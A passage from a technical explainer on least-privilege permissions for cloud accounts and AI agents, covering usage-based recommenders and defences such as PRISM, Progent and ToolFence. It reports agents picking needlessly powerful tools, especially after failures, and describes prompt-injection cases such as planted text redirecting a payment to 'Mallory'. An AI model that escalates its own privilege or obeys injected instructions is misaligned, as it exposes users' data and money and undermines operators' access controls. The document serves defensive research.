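Google's IAM recommender makes a similar comparison over at most 90 days. By default, it recommends nothing until it has 90 days of data. Administrators can reduce this minimum to 30 or 60 days for roles granted on a single project, but Google warns that this may make the recommendations less accurate.

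The recommender also uses machine learning to predict which unused permissions an account will need. If many accounts that use permissions A and B also use C, it may recommend keeping C for an account that has so far used only A and B. The predictions also draw on which permissions Google groups together in its standard roles and how similar the permissions' names are. For the service account with 5,069 permissions, it predicted that the account would need one more permission, to look up the project's details, and suggested replacing "Editor" with a role that controls stored files.

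Administrators often have to choose between a custom role that contains only the recommended permissions but that they must maintain themselves, and a standard role that Google updates but that may include many permissions the account has never used.

Both tools leave the final decision to a person. Google Cloud says it never recommends removing a permission that the account used in the last 90 days, but it cannot guarantee that its recommendations won't break anything. The administrator is responsible for testing the changes and restoring permissions if needed. Restoring them is easier if the administrator detaches the old policy and keeps it for a while. In AWS's example, one policy exists only inside the role and the recommended steps end with deleting it, so it would be sensible to save a copy first.

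The records behind these recommendations also have gaps. AWS's record of when an account last used each service includes refused attempts, and AWS refers administrators to CloudTrail, its log of calls, to find out which ones succeeded. AWS's record of individual actions covers management operations, such as creating or deleting a resource, but not operations on the data itself, which is a serious omission for an agent that mainly reads and writes files. AWS's usage record also excludes access granted by a policy on the resource itself, and Google's recommendations do not account for access granted through access control lists.

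Google's record can also overstate use. A program can ask Google which permissions on a list it holds, and the recommender counts this as using every permission on the list. An agent that checks its own access each time it starts could therefore make a very broad role look fully used.

### Needs that the record misses

A permission that an account has not used for 90 days may still be necessary. Suppose the need for it arises at random, at an average rate *r*. Divide a window of length *T* into *n* short intervals, so that the chance of the need arising in each is about *rT*/*n*. The chance that it arises in none of them is (1 − *rT*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches e^(−*rT*) as the intervals get shorter. If the need arises once a year on average, *rT* is 90/365 for a 90-day window, and the chance that the need does not arise in that window is e^(−0.247), or about 78%.

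| Average frequency of the need | Missed by 30 days | Missed by 90 days | Missed by 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 37% | 5% | less than 0.1% |
| Once a quarter | 72% | 37% | 1% |
| Once a year | 92% | 78% | 33% |
| Once in five years | 98% | 95% | 80% |

AWS keeps its record of service use for at least 400 days, so an administrator can look further back than the default 90. But even 400 days of records would miss a third of yearly needs. Reducing that to 5% would take about three years of records, and the agent would keep its excess access while they accumulated.

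Many tasks that need permissions run on a schedule. A 90-day window that starts on a random date misses a fixed annual job about 75% of the time, but always catches a monthly one. AWS gives the example of a backup role that runs only at the end of each month. With a 28-day tracking period, the tool can report the role's permissions as unused just before the next backup. AWS also warns about roles reserved for disaster recovery and about deployment pipelines, which may create a storage area once and need the same permissions much later to change or delete it.

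The 78% figure applies only to permissions that are needed about once a year, not to all permissions that the record lists as unused. Suppose an account holds 1,000 permissions, needs ten of them about once a year each, and never needs the other 990. A 90-day record will show about two of the ten in use and list the other 998 as unused. About eight of those 998 are necessary, so removing one at random is safe more than 99% of the time, but removing all 998 will eventually cause about eight failures.

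Watching for refusals after a removal has the same weakness, since a yearly need has a 92% chance of not arising in the first 30 days. A month without refusals is therefore weak evidence that no rare need exists. This matters more when the permission is hard to restore after a refusal. Someone can fix a failed annual report the same afternoon, but a disaster-recovery role will fail during an outage, when the people and systems needed to repair it may be unavailable.

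### How much access goes unused

The *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which Microsoft (2023) announced in March 2023, found that identities on several cloud platforms used only 1% of the permissions they held. These identities can belong to people or programs. Programs' identities used less than 5% of their permissions, and more than 80% of programs' identities were inactive.

Inactive accounts can greatly affect such an average, because each has an excess ratio of 100%. If 80% of accounts are inactive and the others use 5% of their permissions, the average account uses 1%. The usual remedy for an inactive account is to disable it, whereas an active one needs the more careful narrowing described above.

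Other editions of Microsoft's report found a similar excess but measured it differently. The *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) said that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. The *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) counted 209 million identities in Microsoft's customers' clouds during 2023 and said that only 2% of 51,000 permissions were used. Because there were far more identities than permissions, the 51,000 must be different kinds of permission, so the 2% may not be comparable with the earlier 1%.

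The 2024 edition drew on customers of Microsoft's permission-management product. They were not a random sample of companies, and Microsoft had a commercial interest in showing that excess access was common. But even if the true average were several times the reported 1% or 2%, most permissions would still be unused.

Academic researchers have also found excess access in software development. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues studied about 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs such as testing code whenever somebody changes it, in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (2022). They classed 99.8% of the workflows as over-privileged because those workflows had read and write access to the repository instead of read-only access. The 99.8% is the share of workflows that were over-privileged, not the share of permissions that were unnecessary. A figure so close to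 100% probably reflects a default setting that few developers changed.

No comparable measurement seems to have been published for deployed AI agents. Researchers have instead tested whether models choose tools with more power than a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models a choice of tools that could all do the job but had different levels of privilege. Six models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

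Those percentages may not carry over to ordinary work. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that real tools often complement each other, and that a task may legitimately require writing files or running programs. It also cites AuthBench, which tests whether models can work out which permissions a task needs before starting it. Its results showed substantial over-privilege among ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

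### Why agents' records are harder to interpret

A new agent has no activity record. If its operator gives it a broad role and waits for Google's default 90 days of data before narrowing it, the agent will keep the full role for that time. The operator could start with a narrow role instead, but would then have to guess what the agent needs.

If an agent uses delegated access or a copied key, its activity record may also include calls made by people and other programs. A permission that only the user needs can then appear to be one the agent needs. Giving the agent its own identity avoids this, as long as its tool servers don't make the calls with their own credentials.

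The calculation above also assumes that needs arise at a constant rate, but an agent's user can ask for something new at any time. Even a perfect record has limited value when it combines many tasks. Suppose an agent has 40 tools and uses all of them over a quarter, but only two in any one task. Its excess ratio for the quarter is zero, although during each task it has 38 tools it doesn't need. Removing those 38 requires a policy written for each task.

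The record may also contain actions that the agent should never have taken. An agent might use a powerful tool when a weaker one would do, as the models in Yang and colleagues' tests did, or it might follow an injected instruction. Usage-based analysis counts both as evidence of need. Google won't recommend removing any permission used in the last 90 days, so a single successful attack could keep it from recommending removal of the permission the attacker used. Administrators should therefore check why an agent made its rarer and more dangerous calls before relying on its record. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends that people review agents' roles alongside automated analysis, partly because people know about upcoming work that will need permissions not currently in use.

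Refusals are also less informative with agents. A conventional program that loses a necessary permission usually fails noticeably, but an agent may find another way to finish the task. Yang and colleagues found that many agents moved to broader and more powerful tools after repeated setbacks. If an administrator removes a weak tool and leaves a strong one that can do the same work, the agent may end up using more privilege than before, so it makes sense to remove the strong tool first.

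### Testing what a task needs

Experiments can show whether an agent needs the tools it uses. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment that can be reset after each attempt, and takes tools away to see whether the agent still completes the task. This counterfactual removal measures a tool's necessity as the chance of success with the tool minus the chance without it, while the other available tools stay the same. A tool with a necessity near zero can be removed, even if the agent calls it often.

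One test case is an assistant with 47 tools whose task is to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Without the tool for reading cloud files, its success rate fell from 93% to 5%. Without the tool for creating reports, it fell to 8%. Removing the terminal, which can run arbitrary commands, made no measurable difference, and the agent read copies of the logs in cloud storage instead. The agent had used the terminal to search the logs in 31% of runs, so selecting tools by call frequency would have kept it.

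Whether a tool is necessary can depend on which other tools are available. If either of two tools can do a job, removing just one has no effect, so both look unnecessary, but removing both makes the task fail. Testing every combination would catch this, but *M* tools have 2^*M* combinations, or over a trillion for 40 tools. PRISM therefore trains a model to predict success from the task description and the set of available tools, using 512 sandbox runs for each benchmark. It concentrates those runs on combinations that are hard to predict, include risky tools or leave the agent with few tools.

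PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles, so an administrator reviews a handful of tool sets instead of one per task. A separate model assigns each new task to a role from its description. When the model's confidence is low, the agent gets only the tools that the two most likely roles share, and the user has to approve the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

PRISM also accounts for possible attacks when choosing the tools for each role. It maps which tools can pass useful information to others, for example when one tool returns a password that another accepts. It then uses this map to calculate the reach of a compromise, which is the largest share of all high-risk tools that an attacker could get to from any single starting tool. High-risk tools are those that can do irreversible harm or send data out.

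Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks, averaging the results over four models.

| | Tools available | Tasks completed | Reach of a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 45.7 | 79.4% | 100% |
| RoleMiner, based on call records | 21.4 | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| GNRM, based on call records | 19.0 | 67.8% | 61.7% |
| Progent, based on written policies | 14.0 | 76.3% | 33.8% |
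| PRISM | 9.9 | 78.2% | 15.9% |

The two methods based on call records left the agent with about twice as many tools as PRISM did, yet the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with PRISM. Luo and colleagues explain that these methods discarded tools the agent needed but rarely called, and kept risky ones it called often. When they replaced PRISM's removal tests with call frequencies and changed nothing else, task success fell to 69.5% and the reach of a compromise rose to 31.2%.

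The reach figures come from PRISM's own map of the tools, so a test with real injected instructions is a useful check. The AgentDojo benchmark includes 486 such cases. The agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of them with full access, 20.5% under Progent and 6.1% under PRISM. Most of the remaining failures involved tasks that required write access. Luo and colleagues wrote the Progent policies themselves, and someone more familiar with Progent might have got better results from it.

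PRISM seems to reduce task completion only slightly. The completion rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than with full access, or about four tasks in 325. This difference was not statistically significant, although that does not prove there was no loss. PRISM did less well on ToolEmu, the benchmark with the most tools and the highest share of risky ones, where it completed 71.3% of tasks and the reach of a compromise was 23.6%. The four models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. Newer models may be better at finding substitutes for a missing tool, in which case they would need fewer tools than the tested models did.

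The method also requires a realistic sandbox and a reliable way to tell whether a task succeeded. Benchmarks supply both, but a company may have neither for work such as negotiating with a supplier. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated tools return a narrower range of results than real ones, so PRISM may flag a tool as unnecessary when the deployed agent would need it. They tested only single agents, and PRISM relies on the mix of tasks staying fairly stable.

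For rare needs, PRISM has a clear advantage over waiting for a record to build up, because an operator can rehearse a task such as disaster recovery in the sandbox and find out which tools the agent needs for it. But PRISM can also remove a tool that is needed only for a task nobody thought to include.

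## Limiting an agent's permissions to its current task

PRISM groups tasks into roles, but an agent's task normally arrives as text, so software can also work out permissions for each task separately. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with two requests to an email assistant. The assistant needs the tool that sends email if the user asks it to send Alice an update, but not if the user asks for a summary of unread messages. If it has the tool while summarizing, an instruction hidden in one of the messages could make it send private material to a stranger. A fixed set of permissions that covers both requests is therefore too wide for the summary, while one that fits the summary makes the update impossible. Each new kind of task can also add permissions to the fixed set that the agent doesn't need for its other tasks.

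Companies accept excess permissions for their staff because nobody can reissue an employee's permissions for each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that companies don't have to do the same for agents, since a program can read the task and choose permissions in well under a second. The difficulty is getting the program to choose the right permissions.

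### Five levels of access

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, and the agent has a tool called `send_money(recipient, amount)`. The agent's access can be narrowed at five levels.

| Level | A possible limit for this task | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Show the payment tool and hide the email tool | Any payment to anyone |
| Individual calls | Allow one payment, after the agent has read the bill | A payment to the wrong person |
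| Arguments | Fix the recipient as BillPay and the amount as $100 | Reading the user's other financial records |
| Data returned | Return this bill and not the whole account history | Handing the task to a sub-agent with wider access |
| Authority passed on | Let a sub-agent read the bill but not pay it | Mistakes within the limits |

Hiding a tool only works if the agent program also rejects calls to hidden tools. Iyer and Babu (2026) explicitly assume this for their system, RACG, in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. RACG keeps a risky tool out of the agent's menu until the task needs it and a trusted step has authorised its use. For example, the tool for sending email appears only after such a step has confirmed the recipient. Once the tool is visible, however, RACG does not stop the agent from calling it with bad arguments. Many developers start with even less protection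 than RACG provides. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of agent frameworks, the software kits used to build agents. The audit found that the frameworks controlled which tools were available but did not authorise each call by default.

Limiting an agent to the tools its task needs does not prevent it from misusing them. In an example from *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), an attacker plants text that leads the agent to call `send_money(Mallory, 100)` instead of `send_money(BillPay, 100)`. Both calls use the same tool and amount, so neither a rule that allows the tool nor a $100 cap on payments would stop the theft. The check has to cover the recipient. If the user named BillPay, the check can compare the two names. If the user said only "pay whoever this bill names", the check has to establish that the recipient's name came from that bill and not from another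 document.

An agent can misuse or leak whatever it has read, so it matters to limit the data returned to it. Zhou and Zhang cite AirGapAgent, which limits the private data that reaches a conversation. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which sets the maximum permissions for a whole coding task. When the agent delegates part of the work, it must state which permissions the sub-agent should get, and these cannot exceed that maximum.

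### Whether models choose the narrower tool

These limits would matter less if agents reliably used no more access than they needed. ToolPrivBench, the benchmark in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tests whether they do in 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives the agent six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three have ordinary privileges, and three have more than the task needs. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes one scenario in which the higher-privilege tools include one that writes directly to the employee database and another that uses master credentials to update every company directory.

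The ordinary tools fail at first with a temporary error unrelated to privilege, such as a lost connection. The agent can retry, switch to another ordinary tool or use a powerful one, and has five turns in all. These failures partly explain why six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of scenarios.

That rate includes both poor first choices and poor reactions to failure, and for some models nearly all of it comes from reactions to failure. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool first in five scenarios, or about 1%. It picked one in another 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two, for a total of almost 10%. An operator who tests an agent only when everything works could therefore miss most of these choices.

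Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably stop it from using unnecessarily powerful tools. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Its score for harmful behaviour on a separate test fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions in the prompt to prefer weaker tools helped, though less so after failures. Training the model specifically to avoid excess privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% of scenarios. At that rate, an operator would still want a limit that doesn't depend on the model's choices.

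### Different plans need different permissions

In ToolPrivBench, one call completes each task, but most real tasks take several steps, and the same issue arises when the agent chooses its plan. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a report based on approved records. The agent could process the records on the user's own computer, or it could retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, but the first could produce an equally good report while disclosing much less data. Software that checks only the second plan will wrongly treat all of its permissions as necessary for the task.

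An agent should look for a plan that produces good enough work using only the permissions it already has, and should ask for more access only if it finds none. Formally, if *A*(*π*) is the set of permissions that plan *π* requires and *G* is the set the agent already has, the agent should first look for a good enough plan that satisfies *A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*.

RACG favours safer plans by giving each plan a score and preferring the lowest. In the standard setting, each step adds 1, each medium-risk tool, such as one that edits a calendar entry, adds another 2, and each high-risk tool, such as one that deletes files, adds another 8. A one-step plan that uses a high-risk tool therefore scores 9, so RACG prefers a plan of three read-only steps, which scores 3. Iyer and Babu chose a large penalty for high-risk tools so that the agent would not take an irreversible shortcut to save a few reversible steps.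 The scores depend on people labelling each tool's risk correctly, and they cannot account for tools that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

Zhu and colleagues designed MiniScope to take an agent's proposed plan as given and find the least costly set of permissions that covers it. MiniScope also uses the relationships among OAuth scopes, since a broad scope, such as full access to a mailbox, includes narrower ones, such as permission to read it. In its simplest form, the calculation assigns each scope *s* a cost *c*ₛ and sets *x*ₛ to 1 if the agent receives that scope and to 0 if it doesn't. It minimises the sum of *c*ₛ*x*ₛ while ensuring that at least one chosen scope covers each call in the plan. An intermediary holds the credentials and makes the requests, so the agent never has a reusable token to leak.

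Suppose an agent can find an invoice by reading either all of the user's mail or all of the user's files. Neither scope contains the other, so the principle of least privilege does not determine which is smaller, and someone has to decide which intrusion is worse. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope settles such choices through its cost model, and that its designers do not discuss whether there is only one best answer. MiniScope's choice is only as good as the costs in that model, so it would make sense to show the user both options in such a case.

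### Progent's rules and approvals

An agent cannot fully plan many tasks at the start, because it has to read something before it knows what to do next. Progent starts with a narrow policy, which is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and changes it as the task develops. It blocks any call that no rule allows. In the main example from Shi and colleagues, the user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice.

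1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools. It writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules that allow the agent to read email and post to Slack. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes restricting Slack messages to that recipient. Progent applies this change automatically because it narrows the policy.
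4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing a rule for sending email, the change again needs approval. Without it, Progent blocks the call.

Progent uses an SMT solver, rather than the model's judgment, to check whether a change widens the policy. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Here, it searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If no such call exists, the change is a narrowing and Progent applies it. Otherwise, Progent sends the change to an approver. The operator decides whether the approver is a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or an automatic "yes" or "no".

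Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB. In AgentDojo, agents do banking, travel and office tasks while reading data that contains injected instructions. ASB covers ten further kinds of agent. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. The first policy alone reduced this to 2.5%, and the full system reduced it to 1.0%. On ASB, Progent reduced the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

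In those main tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by having the approver accept every proposed widening. This makes the low attack rates more impressive in one way, but the rates mostly reflect how rarely the model, GPT-4o, wrote a rule that the attacker needed, since the approval step blocked nothing. A person would have had little to approve, because only 6% of updates on AgentDojo widened the policy.

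The 1.0% is far below the 20.5% that Luo and colleagues found for Progent in their PRISM tests. They wrote the policies for those tests themselves and counted any high-risk action. The figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that Progent's protection depends heavily on who or what writes its policies. Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs, such as text that persuades an agent to buy the attacker's product instead of a rival's.

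### ToolFence and the source of an argument

ToolFence focuses more on where the values in a call come from. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and a list of tools that the operator has reviewed, then writes a set of permissions for the task. For each argument that matters, the permission either fixes the exact value from the user's request or names the source the agent must take it from. In the BillPay example, the permission covers one payment of $100 to BillPay.

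A conventional program without a language model checks each call against the task's permissions before the call runs. It confirms that the task allows the tool at this stage, that every sensitive argument has the right value or source, and that the agent has not used up the permission. Nothing in a document the agent reads can create a new permission. If the agent proposes a call that no permission covers, a separate model reviews it and can approve a new permission for that task.

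Li, Cao and Xiao tested ToolFence with four models. The results for Qwen3-max show how much its protection varies with the type of attack.

| Benchmark | Type of attack | Attacks that succeed, without and with ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Injected text in data | 21.2%, 0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| ASB | Injected text and false memories | 40.2%, 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
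| MCPTox | Malicious tool descriptions | 38.1%, 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Instructions spread over many steps | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

CaMeL, a stricter design that tracks data through a special interpreter, also stopped every AgentDojo attack on Qwen3-max. However, the agent completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL. On a subset of 200 cases, it averaged 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 10.3 with ToolFence and 6.3 with no defence.

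In a further test with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, removing only ToolFence's argument checks raised the rate of successful attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%. This supports checking arguments, as in the `send_money` example, although ASB also covers many other kinds of argument.

To look for wrong refusals, Li, Cao and Xiao collected 227 legitimate calls and 285 unauthorised ones. ToolFence accepted all the legitimate calls and five of the unauthorised ones. Checking only the tool would have accepted about 89% of the unauthorised calls, but that comparison overstates ToolFence's advantage because the researchers had added calls that used a permission at the wrong stage or too many times. ToolFence's checks for those two faults caught 226 of the 285 unauthorised calls. Of the other 59, the check on the tool caught 31 and the check on the source of the arguments caught 23.

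Permissions for a task may also have to change when the user changes their instructions. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent booking flights for two passengers, with a price limit for each. If the user changes one passenger's date, the permission for that passenger's old flight should end, but the other passenger's booking should stay authorised. The system records which instructions each permission depends on, so changing an instruction cancels only the permissions that depended on it. If the new flight costs $120 and the limit is $100, the system asks the user to raise that one limit, not to approve the whole trip again. Developers have to write the rules for each type of task in advance, so the system suits an airline better than a general-purpose assistant.

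### PAuth, Conseca and AgenTRIM

Progent and ToolFence both check calls before they reach a service. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAuth, in which the service itself checks the calls. An OAuth token usually allows a type of operation, such as making transfers, and the service cannot check whether the user asked for a particular transfer. PAuth instead uses the user's task to derive a description, called a slice, of the calls each service should expect. The bank's slice might specify one transfer of $100 to BillPay, and the bank can then refuse anything else. The service does not have to trust the agent, but PAuth assumes, as OAuth does, that the parties can communicate securely. Every service would also have to support the new checks before a user could rely on PAuth everywhere.

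Conseca, by Tsai and Bagdasarian, produces a policy just in time and evaluates the agent's actions against it. Zhou and Zhang explain that it derives the policy only from context that someone has designated as trusted. A user's request and her list of colleagues might qualify, but the body of an incoming email would not. Conseca's protection depends on trusting only the right context. If the trusted context includes a shared calendar, for example, an outsider might be able to influence the policy by sending an invitation.

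Yang and colleagues cite AgenTRIM, a system by Betser and colleagues, as an example of tool restriction. Before any task begins, AgenTRIM examines the agent's code and records of past runs to establish which tools the agent really has. During a task, it filters the tools at each step and checks the calls. A policy about tools is unreliable if the list of tools is wrong or a tool's description is misleading. AgenTRIM's preparation addresses this problem, which the other designs mostly assume does not arise.

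### Predicting permissions from the task description

Noyan's system decides which credentials to issue before the agent begins, so an attacker can't steal credentials for permissions the task doesn't need. It grants a permission only if the user's department is allowed to have it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and it doesn't form a prohibited combination with another permission, such as reading a database and making web requests.

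The classifier is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa-large, a small language model with 355 million parameters. It reads the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each of 15 permissions. High-risk permissions require more confidence. The recommended thresholds are 0.8 for the highest risk, 0.6 for medium and 0.4 for the lowest. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks from a fictional company with six departments and tested it on another 100.

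He compared RoBERTa with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples, at slightly looser thresholds. RoBERTa gave at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks and withheld a necessary one in 21%. For Haiku, these figures were 42% and 11%. RoBERTa was more cautious but interrupted more legitimate work.

Noyan also measured how much risk the system removed. He weighted each of the 15 permissions from 1 to 3 by risk, for a total of 31. On average, the department limits alone removed 27.9% of that total, and adding the classifier raised the figure to 84.4%. The difference between the two figures roughly measures the excess access that comes from setting permissions by role instead of by task. However, both figures also count necessary permissions that the system wrongly withheld, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. The combined system withheld a necessary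 permission in 23 of the 100 tasks.

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a system fit for real use should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged here over the 15 types. None of the settings he tried met both conditions.

Three permissions, for reading databases, email and an internal wiki, accounted for 58% of the unnecessary grants at the recommended setting. Noyan thinks dividing such permissions more finely would help more than improving the classifier. A single permission to read databases covers both a list of office locations and the payroll, so an agent that needs only the list can also read the payroll, even when the classifier correctly predicts that the task requires reading a database.

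### Whether a model can be trusted to set the limits

In most of these designs, a language model decides which permissions the agent gets. That model may misjudge the task, and an attacker may be able to manipulate it as easily as the agent. Defenders of these designs reply that the model can predict the permissions a task needs before it or the agent reads any untrusted text, and that a separate program then enforces the limit. CapScope, for example, sets an upper limit on permissions before the agent sees any repository text or tool output. An instruction hidden in a file therefore cannot influence the prediction, and the agent cannot override the limit even if the instruction persuades it to try.

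| Design | What it uses to set limits | When an outsider could influence them |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | The user's request, then tool results | When it updates the policy |
| ToolFence | The user's request and reviewed tool descriptions | When a model reviews a call that no permission covers |
| MiniScope | A proposed plan and its scopes | If the agent makes the plan after reading untrusted text |
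| Conseca | Context designated as trusted | If that context includes an outsider's text |
| Task classifier | The task description | If an outsider's text gets into the description |

Setting an agent's limits from the user's request alone is a good defence against manipulation when the request contains everything needed to set them. The best evidence is Progent's first policy, which the model wrote without seeing any injected text and which stopped most of the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. But this method doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Noyan's test contained only legitimate tasks, and the classifier still granted too many permissions for some and too few for others. When the predicted permissions are wrong, strict enforcement makes wrong refusals more certain.

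An attacker may also have influenced the user's request. All five unauthorised calls that ToolFence accepted came from one AgentDojo task, in which the request gave the attacker's account number as that of the user's "new landlord". ToolFence correctly traced the number to the user but could not detect that someone had deceived her. Noyan acknowledges that his classifier would also grant too many permissions if an attacker could alter the task description. This is a realistic danger when people paste emails into their requests, or when one agent writes another's instructions.

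Permissions are hardest to limit for tasks whose needs become clear only along the way. If the permissions predicted at the start can't be changed, the agent will fail at many of these tasks. When Li, Cao and Xiao removed ToolFence's ability to add permissions during a task, the share of ASB tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time without added permissions and 5.1% with them, so allowing additions weakened security only slightly in that test.

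The additions were riskier on AgentLAB, where attackers spread their instructions over several records so that a harmful action looks like a necessary step in the task. With ToolFence in place, 20.1% to 38.3% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Li, Cao and Xiao found that the reviewing model could approve permissions that were too broad because the records made them seem necessary. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results might similarly lead Progent's updates to relax the limits. Progent's approval step can prevent this, but only if the approver notices. Asking a person to approve every addition may not help much, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

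Zhou and Zhang suggest separating information that helps an agent use a permission from authority to change that permission. Suppose the user lets the agent send a report to a partner company's usual contact. The agent can use a trusted directory to find out that the contact is Alice. If a document contains an instruction to copy Bob as well, following it would require a new permission, which the document has no authority to grant. The system can still adapt, because the user can authorise the agent in advance to follow instructions from her manager's task list, within set bounds. The system would have to track where each piece of information came from, even after the agent has summarised it.

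Critics also argue that ordinary language is too ambiguous to yield exact permissions. *Beyond OAuth* responds that ambiguity is a separate problem from authorisation, which is the problem PAuth addresses. This is partly fair, since an agent with a broad token must interpret the same ambiguous request. But if the agent and the system that sets its limits misread "pay the usual amount" in the same way, the limit will permit the mistake. For high-stakes requests, it would be safer to show the user the exact recipient and amount first.

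A person, instead of the model, could also write the limits for each task. In the experiments in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers supplied the permitted actions and resources, the service checked each request against them, and the model could not add to them. This works well for a task that recurs in the same form, such as a monthly payroll run, but is impractical for an assistant whose user frequently gives it new kinds of tasks.

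The risk of letting a model predict which permissions a task needs depends largely on whether the operator first sets a ceiling. If the agent receives only the predicted permissions that fall within that ceiling, even the worst prediction gives it no more than an agent with fixed permissions would have had. A model that is wrong or manipulated can still leave the agent with unnecessary access or block legitimate work, but it cannot grant anything the operator had ruled out. Noyan's department limits provide such a ceiling, and Progent lets an organisation set fixed prohibitions that no policy for a single task can override. The protection disappears if the operator trusts the model so much that it stops maintaining the ceiling, or lets the model add permissions beyond it.

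## Permissions that expire without anyone revoking them

A permission that fits a task exactly becomes excessive once the task is over. The user could remove it then, but few people go back to check, as Balash and colleagues found with apps connected to Google accounts. Approvals stored by current coding agents can also outlast the context in which users gave them and raise the risk of later attacks (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *When Consent Outlives Context*).

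A permission set to expire ends unless someone renews it, so if everyone forgets about it, the agent loses that access instead of keeping it.

### What can trigger expiry

A permission can expire after a fixed time, after one use, after a period of disuse, or when a task is complete. A coding agent, for example, might need write access to a repository for six minutes to fix a failing build.

| What ends the access | What happens after the fix | Main drawback |
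|---|---|---|
| A one-hour clock | The agent keeps write access for another 54 minutes | A job that takes 70 minutes loses access before it finishes |
| One use | Access ends after the first write | The agent must ask again if the first fix fails |
| 90 days of disuse | The agent keeps write access for another 90 days | Using the permission for anything else restarts the count |
| Completion of the task | Access ends when the tests pass | Software has to recognise that the task is complete |

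Ending access when a task is complete fits least privilege best, but it is the hardest approach to automate because a phone or cloud service usually can't detect what its user is trying to finish. Most systems therefore rely on elapsed time or recorded activity instead, and some combine several triggers.

### One-time permissions

Since Android 11, the prompt for location, microphone or camera access has included the option "Only this time". According to Google's *Request runtime permissions*, the app then has access while it is on the screen and for a short time after the user switches away. If it started a foreground service (a continuing job that Android shows in a persistent notification) while it was on the screen, it keeps access until that service stops. A navigation app can therefore follow a whole journey on one approval, but it has to ask again the next time the user opens it for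 directions.

Chrome added a similar option, "Allow this time", to its desktop version, beginning with Chrome 116. According to Google's *One-time permissions in Chrome*, the permission ends as soon as one of these things happens:

- The user closes the page or leaves it for another.
- Sixteen hours have passed since the user gave permission.
- The page has been in the background for five minutes.
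- The user revokes the permission, or an employer's policy overrides it.

The five-minute rule has an exception for video calls and similar uses. A site can keep using the camera or microphone from a background tab, and the five minutes start only when it stops using them. The 16-hour limit still applies, even if the user forgets to end a call. Chrome pauses location access, however, as soon as the user switches tabs. If the user returns within five minutes, the site can resume without asking.

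People seem willing to give less access when they have the choice. *What's new in Android Privacy* (N-Marandi, 2021) reported that Android users chose to share less of their location about 80% of the time when the prompt let them. The figure combines people who chose "Only this time" with those who allowed access whenever they were using the app.

One-time permissions may also lead people to approve more requests. Google found that users were often not ready to make a lasting decision about a site, and it expects the temporary option to make them more willing to try a feature but less willing to give permanent access. If so, more sites will get access, but for less time. This suits someone trying out a map, but even brief access is enough for a site to copy a location or take a photo.

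### Removing permissions from unused apps

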